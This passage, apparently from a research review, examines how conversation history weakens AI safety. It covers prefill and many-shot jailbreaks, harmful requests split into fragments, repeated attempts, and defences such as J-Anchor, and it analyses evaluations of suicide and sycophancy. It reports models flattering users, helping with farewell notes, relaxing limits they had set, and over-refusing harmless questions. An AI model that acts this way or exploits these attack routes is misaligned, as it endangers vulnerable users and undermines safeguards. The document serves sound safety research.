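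In the paper's interventions, restoring the harm signal in the first half of the reply brought back some refusals, while restoring it in the second half did almost nothing. Blocking the early reply's attention to the prefill raised refusals by 21 percentage points, but blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. A model without safety training depended on the prefill in the same way. The prefill therefore seems to work because models tend to continue a reply the way it began, not because it switches off a special safety mechanism.

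*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two internal signals through the prefill, one linked to refusal and one to harmfulness. It used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on, but at different rates. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal remained above it. The refusal signal recovered more strongly in replies where the model eventually refused.

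Their defence, also called J-Anchor, measures both signals just before the prefill begins and uses them to set a target for each direction linked to refusal:

z* = ρ · max(z_refusal, z_harm)

Each score z is the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless text, and ρ is a strength setting of 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each later token, the defence adds a correction proportional to max(z* − z, 0), where z is the current refusal score and z* is the target. If the starting scores are 1.5 and 2 and ρ is 3, the target is 6. A current score of 1 gives a correction proportional to 5, and a score of 7 gives none. Once the model is writing freely, the correction applies only when the score drops below its own starting value. A separate check leaves the defence off if the request did not look risky.

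### Results at the same length

J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment can be compared directly because Yang and colleagues ran both on the same models and requests with k = 500. A classifier judged only what the model wrote after the prefill. The first three columns of figures give harmful-response rates in percent. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from the public XSTest set that the model refused when there was no prefill.

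| Model | Defence | StrongREJECT | AdvBench | HarmBench | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90.4 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 7.6 |
| | Rethinking | 6.4 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 40.8 |
| | Probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| | J-Anchor | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 92.3 | 94.0 | 90.6 | 12.0 |
| | Rethinking | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 37.6 |
| | Probe | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 60.4 |
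| | J-Anchor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | None | 91.7 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 6.0 |
| | Rethinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| | Probe | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 40.8 |
| | J-Anchor | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |

All three defences work well on harmful requests at this length, and none is best on every model. They differ far more on harmless questions. Rethinking made each model refuse more than a third of these, and so did the probe on the two newer models. Zhang and colleagues had reported that their probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest questions on Gemma 2 9B. Yang and colleagues tested different models, and the probe competed with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as well as Zhang and colleagues did. Even so, the later figures give reason to doubt that the probe's low false-alarm rate carries over to new models.

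In the undefended models, longer prefills led to more harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses was between 54 and 89% with a short, fixed opening and between 83 and 94% with a 500-token prefill. Part of that increase may come from the content of the longer prefills.

J-Anchor also has weaknesses. On a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, 11.5% of the StrongREJECT replies were still harmful at 500 tokens. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions lowered the rate to 0.3%, almost as far as J-Anchor did. A judge that looks for harmful content will count a garbled reply as harmless, so some of the improvement on that model may come from disrupting the text instead of restoring refusal. The models did about as well at mathematics with J-Anchor as without it, but this doesn't rule out such disruption, since the defence should stay off for mathematics questions.

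### Training methods tested on short openings

Removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it refusing. To address this, Coalson and Hong find such a direction, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat the process ten times, finding a new direction each time while keeping all the earlier ones blocked. The aim, which they call fail-closed alignment, is a model that still refuses when one of its mechanisms fails.

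The training includes no prefilled replies, so prefilling tests whether the protection extends to a new kind of history. The researchers began each reply with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a short agreeable opening. After training, the harmful-response rate averaged over five models and all lengths fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama 3 8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5% and alone accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points. Llama 3 8B also had the lowest average rate of the five, 0.5%, against jailbreaks that work through the user's message, so resistance to one type of attack did not guarantee resistance to the other. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefilling.

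The tested lengths overlap with those in the 2024 study, where recovery training brought Llama 2 7B Chat to about 3%, but the results don't show which method is better. The 2024 prefills were the first words of actual harmful answers, the models were mostly different, and Coalson and Hong did not report prefilling results for recovery training. A comparison with the 500-token results would be even less informative.

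*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) presents another method, which trains models to take on a safe role instead of learning stock refusals. When replies began with one fixed agreeable opening, harmful-response rates rose less in most models trained this way than in those given ordinary supervised safety training. The models also refused fewer harmless questions. The test used only one opening, so it doesn't show how the protection changes with k.

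### Who can write the start of a reply

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies, because they control the whole token sequence. With a commercial model, prefilling depends on whether the company's API allows it, and the largest providers differ on this.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers as a way to control the format of an answer or keep a character consistent. By October of that year, Anthropic did not support prefilling with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, an April 2026 note from the software maker Agno, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilled replies.

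Anthropic's documents fit this account. The company's interface reference still describes prefilling but warns that models without support for it return an error. The 7 October entry in its *Release notes* (2026) lists prefilling among the features that can cause errors when developers move from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5, but gives no reason for the change. The method that Zhang and colleagues used on Claude Sonnet 4 cannot be used on models that reject prefills.

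DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a beta setting that forces a reply to begin with text the developer supplies, and developers can supply the model's reasoning as well. Huawei Cloud also supports this for models it hosts, according to documentation updated in August 2026. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a page from LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to models, also lists Mistral and Anthropic. It doesn't separate older Claude models from newer ones, so it is a poor guide to what a particular model accepts.

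Blocking prefills protects only the reply the model is about to write. Developers can still supply earlier assistant turns, including whole conversations in which the assistant has already given unsafe replies.

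## Conversations about suicide and self-harm at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

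The company wrote this after several cases in which people used ChatGPT during acute crises. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) summarizes the complaint in one lawsuit, Raine v. OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a teenager who had first used it for homework and later confided in it.

The statement concerns ordinary use of a product, which few experiments on conversation history can examine, but it gives no failure rates or conversation lengths. It also doesn't establish that the cause is safety training losing its effect. The same sequence of events could result from a user's repeated requests, the model's earlier concessions, or the amount of text. OpenAI attributes some other failures to the separate classifiers that block unsafe replies, which sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. If those classifiers read whole conversations, long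 chats could make them less reliable too, as *LongGuard* found for 15 other classifiers.

### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic has tested several Claude models on suicide and self-harm in three ways, all without a system prompt (the instructions that normally precede a chat).

The first test uses single synthetic messages with no history. Some express a clear risk, some are harmless and some are ambiguous. The second uses simulated conversations in which the user gradually reveals more. In these conversations, a good response may ask a clarifying question or offer sources of help without being overbearing. The model can fail by refusing too much or by revealing too much.

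In the third test, the model takes over partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of them badly. Anthropic calls this prefilling, although only the earlier replies are fixed and the model writes all of the new one.

The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses. The single-message column covers only messages with a clear risk.

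| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Inherited conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The three models score within 1.5 points of each other on single messages but differ by up to 55 points on inherited conversations. The single-message scores are too close to help anyone choose between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

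Part of the reason is that the single-message scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences. Comparing failure rates instead makes the differences a little clearer. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, failures fell by half on single messages (from 2.8% to 1.4%), by about two thirds in simulated conversations and by six sevenths in inherited ones. The single-message test therefore understates the improvement even when failures are counted.

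The tests also require different skills. When a single message expresses a clear risk, the kind of reply the person needs is fairly obvious. In a conversation, the model has to notice the risk as it emerges and decide how much to ask. If it takes over a conversation partway through, it may also have to reverse what an earlier reply said. Testing more single messages would measure more precisely how well a model responds to clear risk, but it would not measure these other skills.

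Blanket refusal does not explain the high single-message scores, because these models refused at most 0.075% of the harmless requests.

### Why the three scores do not form a curve

Scores fall from left to right in the rows for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.5 did better on inherited conversations than on simulated ones, which contradicts the idea that a growing history lowers scores.

The columns differ in their requests, in who wrote the user's messages and the earlier replies, and in the standards for a good answer. The inherited conversations come only from people who chose to send feedback, so they may be unusual. Anthropic cautions that the third test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older one's behaviour, not how likely Claude is to respond well in a chat it handled from the start.

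To measure how the score changes with the amount of history, a researcher could present the final user message of each inherited conversation after none, half and all of the earlier turns. Another version could keep the user's words and replace the older model's replies with good ones. Any difference from the original score would then come from the older model's mistakes.

That second comparison matters most for Opus 4.1, which responded inappropriately in 64% of inherited conversations but also in 44% of the simulated ones, where it wrote all the replies itself. So some of its failures to recover may be its usual behaviour.

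Anthropic says the third test is difficult because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. The scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment suggests that earlier replies may influence a model whether or not it treats them as its own.

### Inherited flattery

The same method gave far worse results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic had the models continue a broad set of older conversations and measured how often they corrected course. The rate was 10% for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

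When Opus 4.5 inherited badly handled conversations, it responded appropriately in 91% of those about suicide and self-harm but corrected course in only 10% of those involving flattery.

Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but testers sometimes found this excessive, so it reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5. That would explain how the models ranked, but it explains less convincingly why even Haiku 4.5 failed to correct course most of the time.

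Part of the explanation may be that, for this test, Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model had responded badly. If some of them needed little correction, a score of 10% would not mean that the model had endorsed flattery in the other 90%.

Opus 4.5 also did well when it wrote all of the assistant's replies itself. In an automated audit, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another model graded the transcript. All three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Opus 4.5 is therefore less likely than its predecessor to start flattering a user, but also less likely to stop when an earlier model has started.

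### Real ChatGPT conversations continued by other models

Huang and colleagues used inherited conversations to test whether chatbots behave in ways that can lead people to confide in them long before asking for anything dangerous. Their rules concern social behaviour, not refusals. For example, a chatbot should not claim to have had human experiences or present itself as a replacement for human company.

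The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of anonymized chats with ChatGPT. The team kept 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke none of the rules but a later one did. At each turn, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's replies, and wrote its own answer. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers.

Each conversation had its own list of rules to check, for a total of 728 checks. Grok 4.7 had the lowest failure rate of the 16 models, failing 20.1% of these checks, compared with 13.8% on a separate set of opening messages. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate, failing 24.0% of the conversation checks and 19.2% on the opening messages.

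This increase doesn't show that the models got worse as the conversations went on. A check counted as failed if any of the model's replies broke the rule, and every conversation had at least two replies. If each reply had an independent 13.8% chance of failing, a conversation with two replies would fail about 26% of the time, which is higher than Grok's actual rate. The comparison is rough because replies within a conversation are not independent. The team had also chosen conversations in which a later reply had failed, and the user's messages in those conversations may be harder to answer well.

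The order of the models is more informative, and it was broadly similar in the two settings, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The main exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from fifth to 11th, and Claude Opus 4.6, from sixth to 14th. Huang and colleagues attribute these drops mainly to flattery and imitation of casual human speech. That resembles Opus 4.5's trouble with inherited flattery, although the earlier replies here came from ChatGPT. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, fell only from fourth to fifth.

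Many of these conversations presumably continue after ChatGPT's first lapse. Comparing the tested models' replies just before and just after that lapse would show whether a lapse in the conversation history makes their own lapses more likely.

### OpenAI's figures for long conversations

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and built a new test from long conversations based on real-world scenarios, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates "over 95% reliability" for its latest models in longer conversations. In a chart from this kind of test, where users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the updated model was safer, and its safety held up better as conversations got longer.

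The text does not give the length or number of the conversations, or an earlier model's score. It also does not specify whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations, which makes a large difference over many turns.

The same update includes other scores, but none of them isolates the effect of length. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored the new model at 91% and its predecessor at 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies without prohibited content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

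The long-conversation figure is the highest of these, but it doesn't show that the model was safer in long conversations than in short ones, because OpenAI made each test difficult in a different way and used different standards. Clinicians who reviewed such replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so some would probably object to replies that an automatic grader had passed.

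### Relative gains without a starting point

In May 2026, a further OpenAI update targeted conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

These are relative gains, and OpenAI doesn't report the underlying rates. In each of the three invented cases below, the safe-response rate improves by 50%.

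| Safe before (%) | Safe after (%) | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 |

In the first case, the updated model still fails most of the time, while in the last it has eliminated three quarters of its unsafe responses. Without a baseline, we can't tell which is closer to the truth, or whether the gain for suicide and self-harm was really larger than the gain for harm to others. A model that already responded safely 86% of the time could not have improved by much more than 16%.

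Because no rate can exceed 100%, a relative gain of 50% means that the earlier safe-response rate on this test was at most 67%, far below the "over 95%" of the previous October. The new test may be harder, because users in the October chart asked openly for instructions, while here the model had to connect a later request with earlier signs of danger. The models may also differ. Either way, the October figure does not apply to every kind of long conversation.

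The update also addressed danger that emerges across separate chats. A model trained for this task writes what OpenAI calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A summary adds information from an earlier chat to the history of a new one. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

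In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, again without baselines. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully, so it's unclear from these figures how much the summaries contributed. Running the same model on the same dangerous conversations with and without the summaries would measure their effect.

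In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead the model to treat an ordinary request as a warning sign, or to miss a real warning sign. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries. That is reassuring about typical use, but such a general comparison could easily miss a rare but serious mistake.

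### When the history changes the right answer

A request that looks ordinary by itself, such as a question about a painkiller dose, can mean something very different after signs of distress. OpenAI gives this as the reason for its May update. Someone who wants to write a letter for their family to read after they have gone could be leaving for a year's work overseas or planning suicide, and the model can only tell which from the earlier conversation.

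To test whether a model uses the conversation history, researchers can ask it the same questions after neutral conversations and after distressed ones. The example below uses three invented models and 100 ordinary questions, each asked once after neutral conversation and once after signs of distress. The middle columns count the replies that address a possible danger before anything else.

| Model | After neutral conversation | After signs of distress | Right responses out of 200 |
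|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 103 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 105 |
| C | 4 | 80 | 176 |

Model A nearly always answers without mentioning a danger, while model B nearly always mentions one. The conversation history barely changes their responses, and each is right about half the time. Model C changes its behaviour most with the history and is right most often. B would have scored highest if researchers had used only the distressed conversations, and A would have if they had used only the neutral ones.

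This limits how far defences against example dialogues can go. A model trained to disregard everything before the last message would produce a flat curve in a many-shot test, but it would also behave like A, so the defence has to be selective.

When a model takes over a conversation from an older model, its next reply should also give a lot of weight to the user's disclosures and very little to the older model's poor answers. A low score on Anthropic's third test could come from failing at either, and the two failures would need opposite fixes.

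### Ordinary tasks after signs of distress

Results from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, suggest that recent models have more trouble with tasks that look ordinary than with explicit requests for help with suicide. In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who were experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Many of these users were difficult borderline cases. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, or ten turns. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

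The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often than older models did. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the writing was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not good at detecting such distress and help with the task anyway.

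As in the medication scenarios, the earlier messages seem to have had too little influence on the reply.

Transluce points out that creative writing is a grey area. Many people write about suicide without being in danger, and a model that treated every dark story as an emergency would serve them poorly. Simulated users make it look easier than it is to judge who is at risk, because the researchers already have that information and a model talking to a real person doesn't.

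### Claude's results in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows that the gap between single messages and conversations remains. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, following descriptions that policy experts wrote. The first two columns of percentages are for models without a system prompt, and the third is for claude.ai, where the system prompt includes guidance on conversations about suicide and self-harm.

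| Model | Single messages | Conversations | Conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3 | 60 (±14) | 94 (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3 | 69 (±9) | 90 (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 63 (±10) | 90 (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3 | 58 (±14) | 100 |
| Mythos 5 | 99.7 | 54 (±14) | not available |

A conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately throughout, which widens the gap, but the single-message failure rate is too low for this to explain the result. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being appropriate, 93% of ten-turn conversations would pass.

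The standard is also stricter in conversations. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. They counted these as weaknesses even though neither involves giving dangerous information and every such reply also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support.

The margins of error are wide. If they are 95% intervals, ±14 points around 60% implies a test of only about 50 conversations, too few to rank these models. Opus 4.5's earlier score of 86% also doesn't establish that Claude has become worse, because Anthropic updates its evaluations between releases. Still, some decline may be real. Anthropic reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm when it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt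 with them.

Fable 5.1's pass rate rose by 34 points with the system prompt. A system prompt is part of the history, so here a history made the replies considerably safer. In the many-shot experiments, by contrast, refusals placed at the start of the context did little. One possible reason for the difference is that written guidance on how to handle a particular subject is more useful than examples of refusals. Another is that these users did not fill the context with hundreds of harmful dialogues.

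The guidance might stop working after several hundred messages, since Kim and colleagues' results suggested that an opening instruction might lose influence as more text follows it. Running the same conversations at several lengths, with and without the system prompt, would test this.

Transluce, however, did not find models generally safer in chatbot apps than through the developer interface, apart from the banners that display crisis resources. Claude could be an exception, or the two sets of simulated users may test different weaknesses. Anthropic recommends that developers who build their own products on Claude add comparable safeguards, because their users don't get the claude.ai prompt automatically.

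Reviewers also noticed that in long conversations, across several areas of harm, Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic describes sustaining such judgements over a long conversation as an area for improvement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rates that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

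The mental health section of the Fable 5.1 card has no test in which the model continues a conversation begun by an older model, so it can't show whether Fable 5.1 recovers from an older model's mistakes as well as Opus 4.5 did. This matters because a user can return to an old chat after the company has replaced the model behind it.

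## What the studies share and where they differ

The experiments on conversation history differed in the units they used, who or what wrote the earlier turns, and how they measured failure. Many also changed the request as the history grew.

| Case | What it counted | Range | Who wrote the earlier assistant turns | Same request throughout? | Outcome | Change as the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
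| Many-shot examples (Anil and colleagues) | Example dialogues | Up to 256 | Another model | Yes | Harmful-response rate, negative log-likelihood | S-shaped rise in the rate, power-law fall in the negative log-likelihood |
| Full context windows (Kim and colleagues) | Tokens | Up to 128,000 | The researchers, mostly from public datasets | Yes | Harmful-response rate | Uneven, with a jump near the window's limit in some models |
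| Background text (Fu and colleagues) | Tokens | 0–64,000 | Nobody | Yes, inside the text | Safe-response rate | Nearly flat in most models |
| Padded agent tasks (Hadeliya and colleagues) | Tokens | 0–200,000 | Nobody | Yes | Refusal rate | Up in one model, down in another |
| Medication questions (Jamil and Schmitt) | Turns | 1–3 | The model under test | No, only the aim | Unsafe rate per turn, any-turn failure rate, collapse rate | Sharp rise at turn 2, partial recovery at turn 3 |
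| Adversarial dialogues (Song and colleagues) | Turns | 2–10 | The model under test | No, only the aim | Harmful-response rate | Somewhat higher than for single messages |
| Persistent user (Salmani and Lewis) | Turns | 1–51 | The model under test | No, only the aim | Safe-response rate per turn | Steep fall to turn 6, slower fall afterwards |
| Prefilled replies (Qi and colleagues, *Any-Depth Alignment*) | Tokens of the reply | 0–2,500 | Another model | Yes | Harmful-response rate, refusal rate | Steep change within 25 tokens, then little |
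| Inherited conversations (Anthropic) | No scale | – | Older Claude models | Yes | Share of appropriate replies | No curve |

Several of these effects grow fastest near the beginning. The first five prefilled tokens and the first follow-up question about medicines each produced most of the total change. The many-shot rates barely moved over the first eight examples, but the negative log-likelihood still fell most per example at the start. The clearest exception is the jump Kim and colleagues found near the limit of the context window.

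### Why the slopes have no common unit

Comparing these effects per token is misleading, because a prefilled token begins the model's answer, while a token in an example dialogue is a small part of one demonstration. Five prefilled tokens raised Llama 2 7B Chat's harmful-response rate by about 40 percentage points, or 8 points per token. Nearly 70,000 tokens of examples raised Claude 2.0's rate on deception requests by about 73 points, or 0.001 points per token, which is thousands of times smaller.

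Turns also vary in length and content. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much longer replies than GPT-5.4 Mini to the same medication questions, so by turn three the two models' conversation histories had very different lengths. A turn in a live conversation may also contain a refusal, whereas the assistant complies in every example of a standard many-shot history.

The slope can change even within a single study. In the conversations with a persistent user, the safe-response rate fell by about 9 points per reply up to the sixth reply and by about 0.4 points per reply after that. The many-shot slope is an exponent, which can't be converted into points per turn. A fair comparison would use the same model and requests with two fully described histories, and compare the rates after each.

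### More replies, more chances to fail

In their work on state-dependent failures, Li and colleagues attribute many multi-turn failures to changes in the model's state as the history grows. But the chance of at least one failure rises with conversation length even if the model's behaviour never changes. If each reply has an independent 95% chance of being safe, 73.5% of six-reply conversations (0.95⁶) stay safe throughout, but only about 7% of 51-reply conversations (0.95⁵¹) do.

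Independence is a strong assumption. In every row of this table, 95% of replies are safe at each turn, and the rows differ only in how the risk of an unsafe reply is spread across conversations.

| Risk of an unsafe reply | Safe through 6 replies (%) | Safe through 51 replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per reply in every conversation | 73.5 | 7 |
| 10% per reply in half of them, none in the rest | 77 | 50 |
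| Certain in 5% of them, none in the rest | 95 | 95 |

The share of conversations with at least one failure in 51 replies is 93%, 50% or 5%, although testing any single turn would give the same failure rate in all three cases.

Risk varies between requests in practice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 replies from Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 requests. As sampling became more random, the average probability that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the most extreme settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose, because more requests had a small risk instead of almost none.

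*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted curves to repeated jailbreak attempts on HarmBench requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the fit implies a success rate of about 3% after one attempt and 44% after 100. If every request had the same 3% chance on every attempt, the success rate after 100 would be 96%. In the fit, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. This is much like the many-shot law, but the attempts did not build on one another as turns in a conversation do. A power law alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning from its context.

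Uneven risk can also make a model look firmer as a conversation continues. In the second row of the table, the chance of failure among conversations that have not yet failed falls from 5% at the first reply to 3.7% at the sixth, because many of the risky ones have already dropped out. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which studied whether models give way when a user disputes an answer, found this kind of decline. Among conversations with no earlier concession, the chance of conceding was highest at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and question set. The paper concludes that stronger pressure added little. That may be right, but the chance could have fallen even if every later challenge had been just as effective, because the easiest cases would have dropped out first. The same ambiguity applies to the medication conversations, where first failures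 became rarer at turn three.

Rates at each turn avoid both problems if they include every conversation, even those that have already failed. Salmani and Lewis reported such rates, and they fell steeply. They would have stayed level if the risk were constant, so something in the conversations changed.

A history of refusals may also protect a model. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) had one copy of DeepSeek-Chat try to persuade another on 50 subjects, in eight separate conversations with no shared memory. The persuader succeeded at least once on 96% of the subjects. The paper argues that the target was vulnerable because it could not see its earlier refusals and stay consistent with them. But eight conversations would also produce a 96% rate if each had an independent one-in-three chance of success. Supporting the argument would require a second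 group of conversations in which the target kept its memory.

### Attempt budgets

An attacker who can retry, rewind or start again gets more chances than there are turns in the conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%, but the first was scored on the most promising of 392 replies to each request and the second on a single reply. Even a request with a 1% chance of succeeding per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

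They also put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study that took only one reply per request had reported 31% for the same requests. The 83% exaggerates the danger, because many of the requests were harmless, including ordinary questions about dating apps. Still, this baseline is higher than the success rates of most of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study on the same model.

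*MT-JailBench* measured how budgets affect multi-turn attacks by running five published methods twice on four models. The first run used each method's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges. The second limited every method to 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Between the first run and the second, changes in success rates ranged from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 36. On Llama 3 70B, one method's rate fell from 60% to 24% while another's stayed at 92.5%, so no single correction would make the original figures comparable.

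Ulurmak and Kurban note that single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn rates measure different things. Combining them into one robustness curve makes sense only if the tests use the same attacks, judges and sampling rules. They recommend setting attempt budgets before a test and reporting the result at each budget. For multi-turn tests, researchers should also report whether the conversation starts afresh between trials.

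### Judges whose errors change with the history

*MT-JailBench* also kept the attack outputs fixed and counted an attack as successful only if three automatic judges agreed. This lowered the reported success rates by 5 to 69 percentage points. Requiring unanimity can only lower a rate, but some of the drops were large. One method's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87% to 18%. With equal budgets and unanimous judges, the method that originally scored highest on GPT-4o came third, and the one originally in fourth place came first.

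For studies of history, the greater danger is a judge whose errors depend on the length or tone of the conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the expected measured rate:

measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

α is the true harmful-response rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. These invented cases, in percent, show what can go wrong.

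| History and judge | True rate | Caught (TPR) | Wrongly flagged (FPR) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 10 | 90 | 2 | 10.8 |
| Hostile history, more false alarms | 10 | 90 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Long history, more misses | 25 | 40 | 2 | 11.5 |

In the second row, the measured rate doubles although the model's behavior is unchanged. In the third, the model is much less safe, but the test result barely changes. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve this, because the judge can be equally accurate in two conditions but make different kinds of errors in each.

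False alarms also accumulate. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will find at least one failure in about 40% of 51-reply conversations, even if the model never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found many such errors among repeated jailbreak attempts. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had marked harmful to be harmful, although the paper swaps the corresponding percentages. On a balanced selection of replies, four other judges did little better than chance on average.

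That result makes judges look less accurate than they are overall, because the sample left out every reply the first judge had not flagged, including the plain refusals that judges usually label correctly. It also shows that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary replies, such as the 98% reported for Claude 2.0, may not hold for doubtful ones. The paper's advice to look for several flagged replies per request before counting a success would also suit long conversations.

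### When the history holds part of the request

Sometimes the last message is harmless by itself and the harmful aim lies in the earlier text. Fu and colleagues tested this case by placing harmful requests in background text and ending with a neutral question. As a control, they stated each request clearly. For the main experiment, they wrote three more versions of each request, splitting its aim across two, three or four fragments, none of which stated it in full. They kept the background lengths and the final question the same.

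The table gives the average safe-response rates of 15 models, in percent.

| Form of the aim | No background text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Inferred from fragments | 55 | 43 | 42 |

Without any background text, splitting up the aim lowered scores by 45 points. Adding 64,000 tokens of background text lowered them by another 13 points, compared with 5 when the aim was explicit. The models differed widely. At the longest setting, GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 82% on the three fragmented forms, while Gemini 3 Flash scored between 2% and 14%.

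A model that failed to piece the aim together would have counted as safe, so confusion cannot explain the unsafe replies. The researchers also split harmless aims into fragments to test how well models could reconstruct them. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed all of the harmless aims split into four fragments, but it responded safely to 40% of the harmful counterparts.

More reasoning effort made safe responses more common. On GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, the average safe-response rate rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. For the smaller GPT-oss model, the share of cases where it never identified the combined aim as harmful in its written reasoning fell from 73% to 13% as effort increased. The written reasoning may not record everything the model computed, but it is consistent with the model often completing the task without first assessing it.

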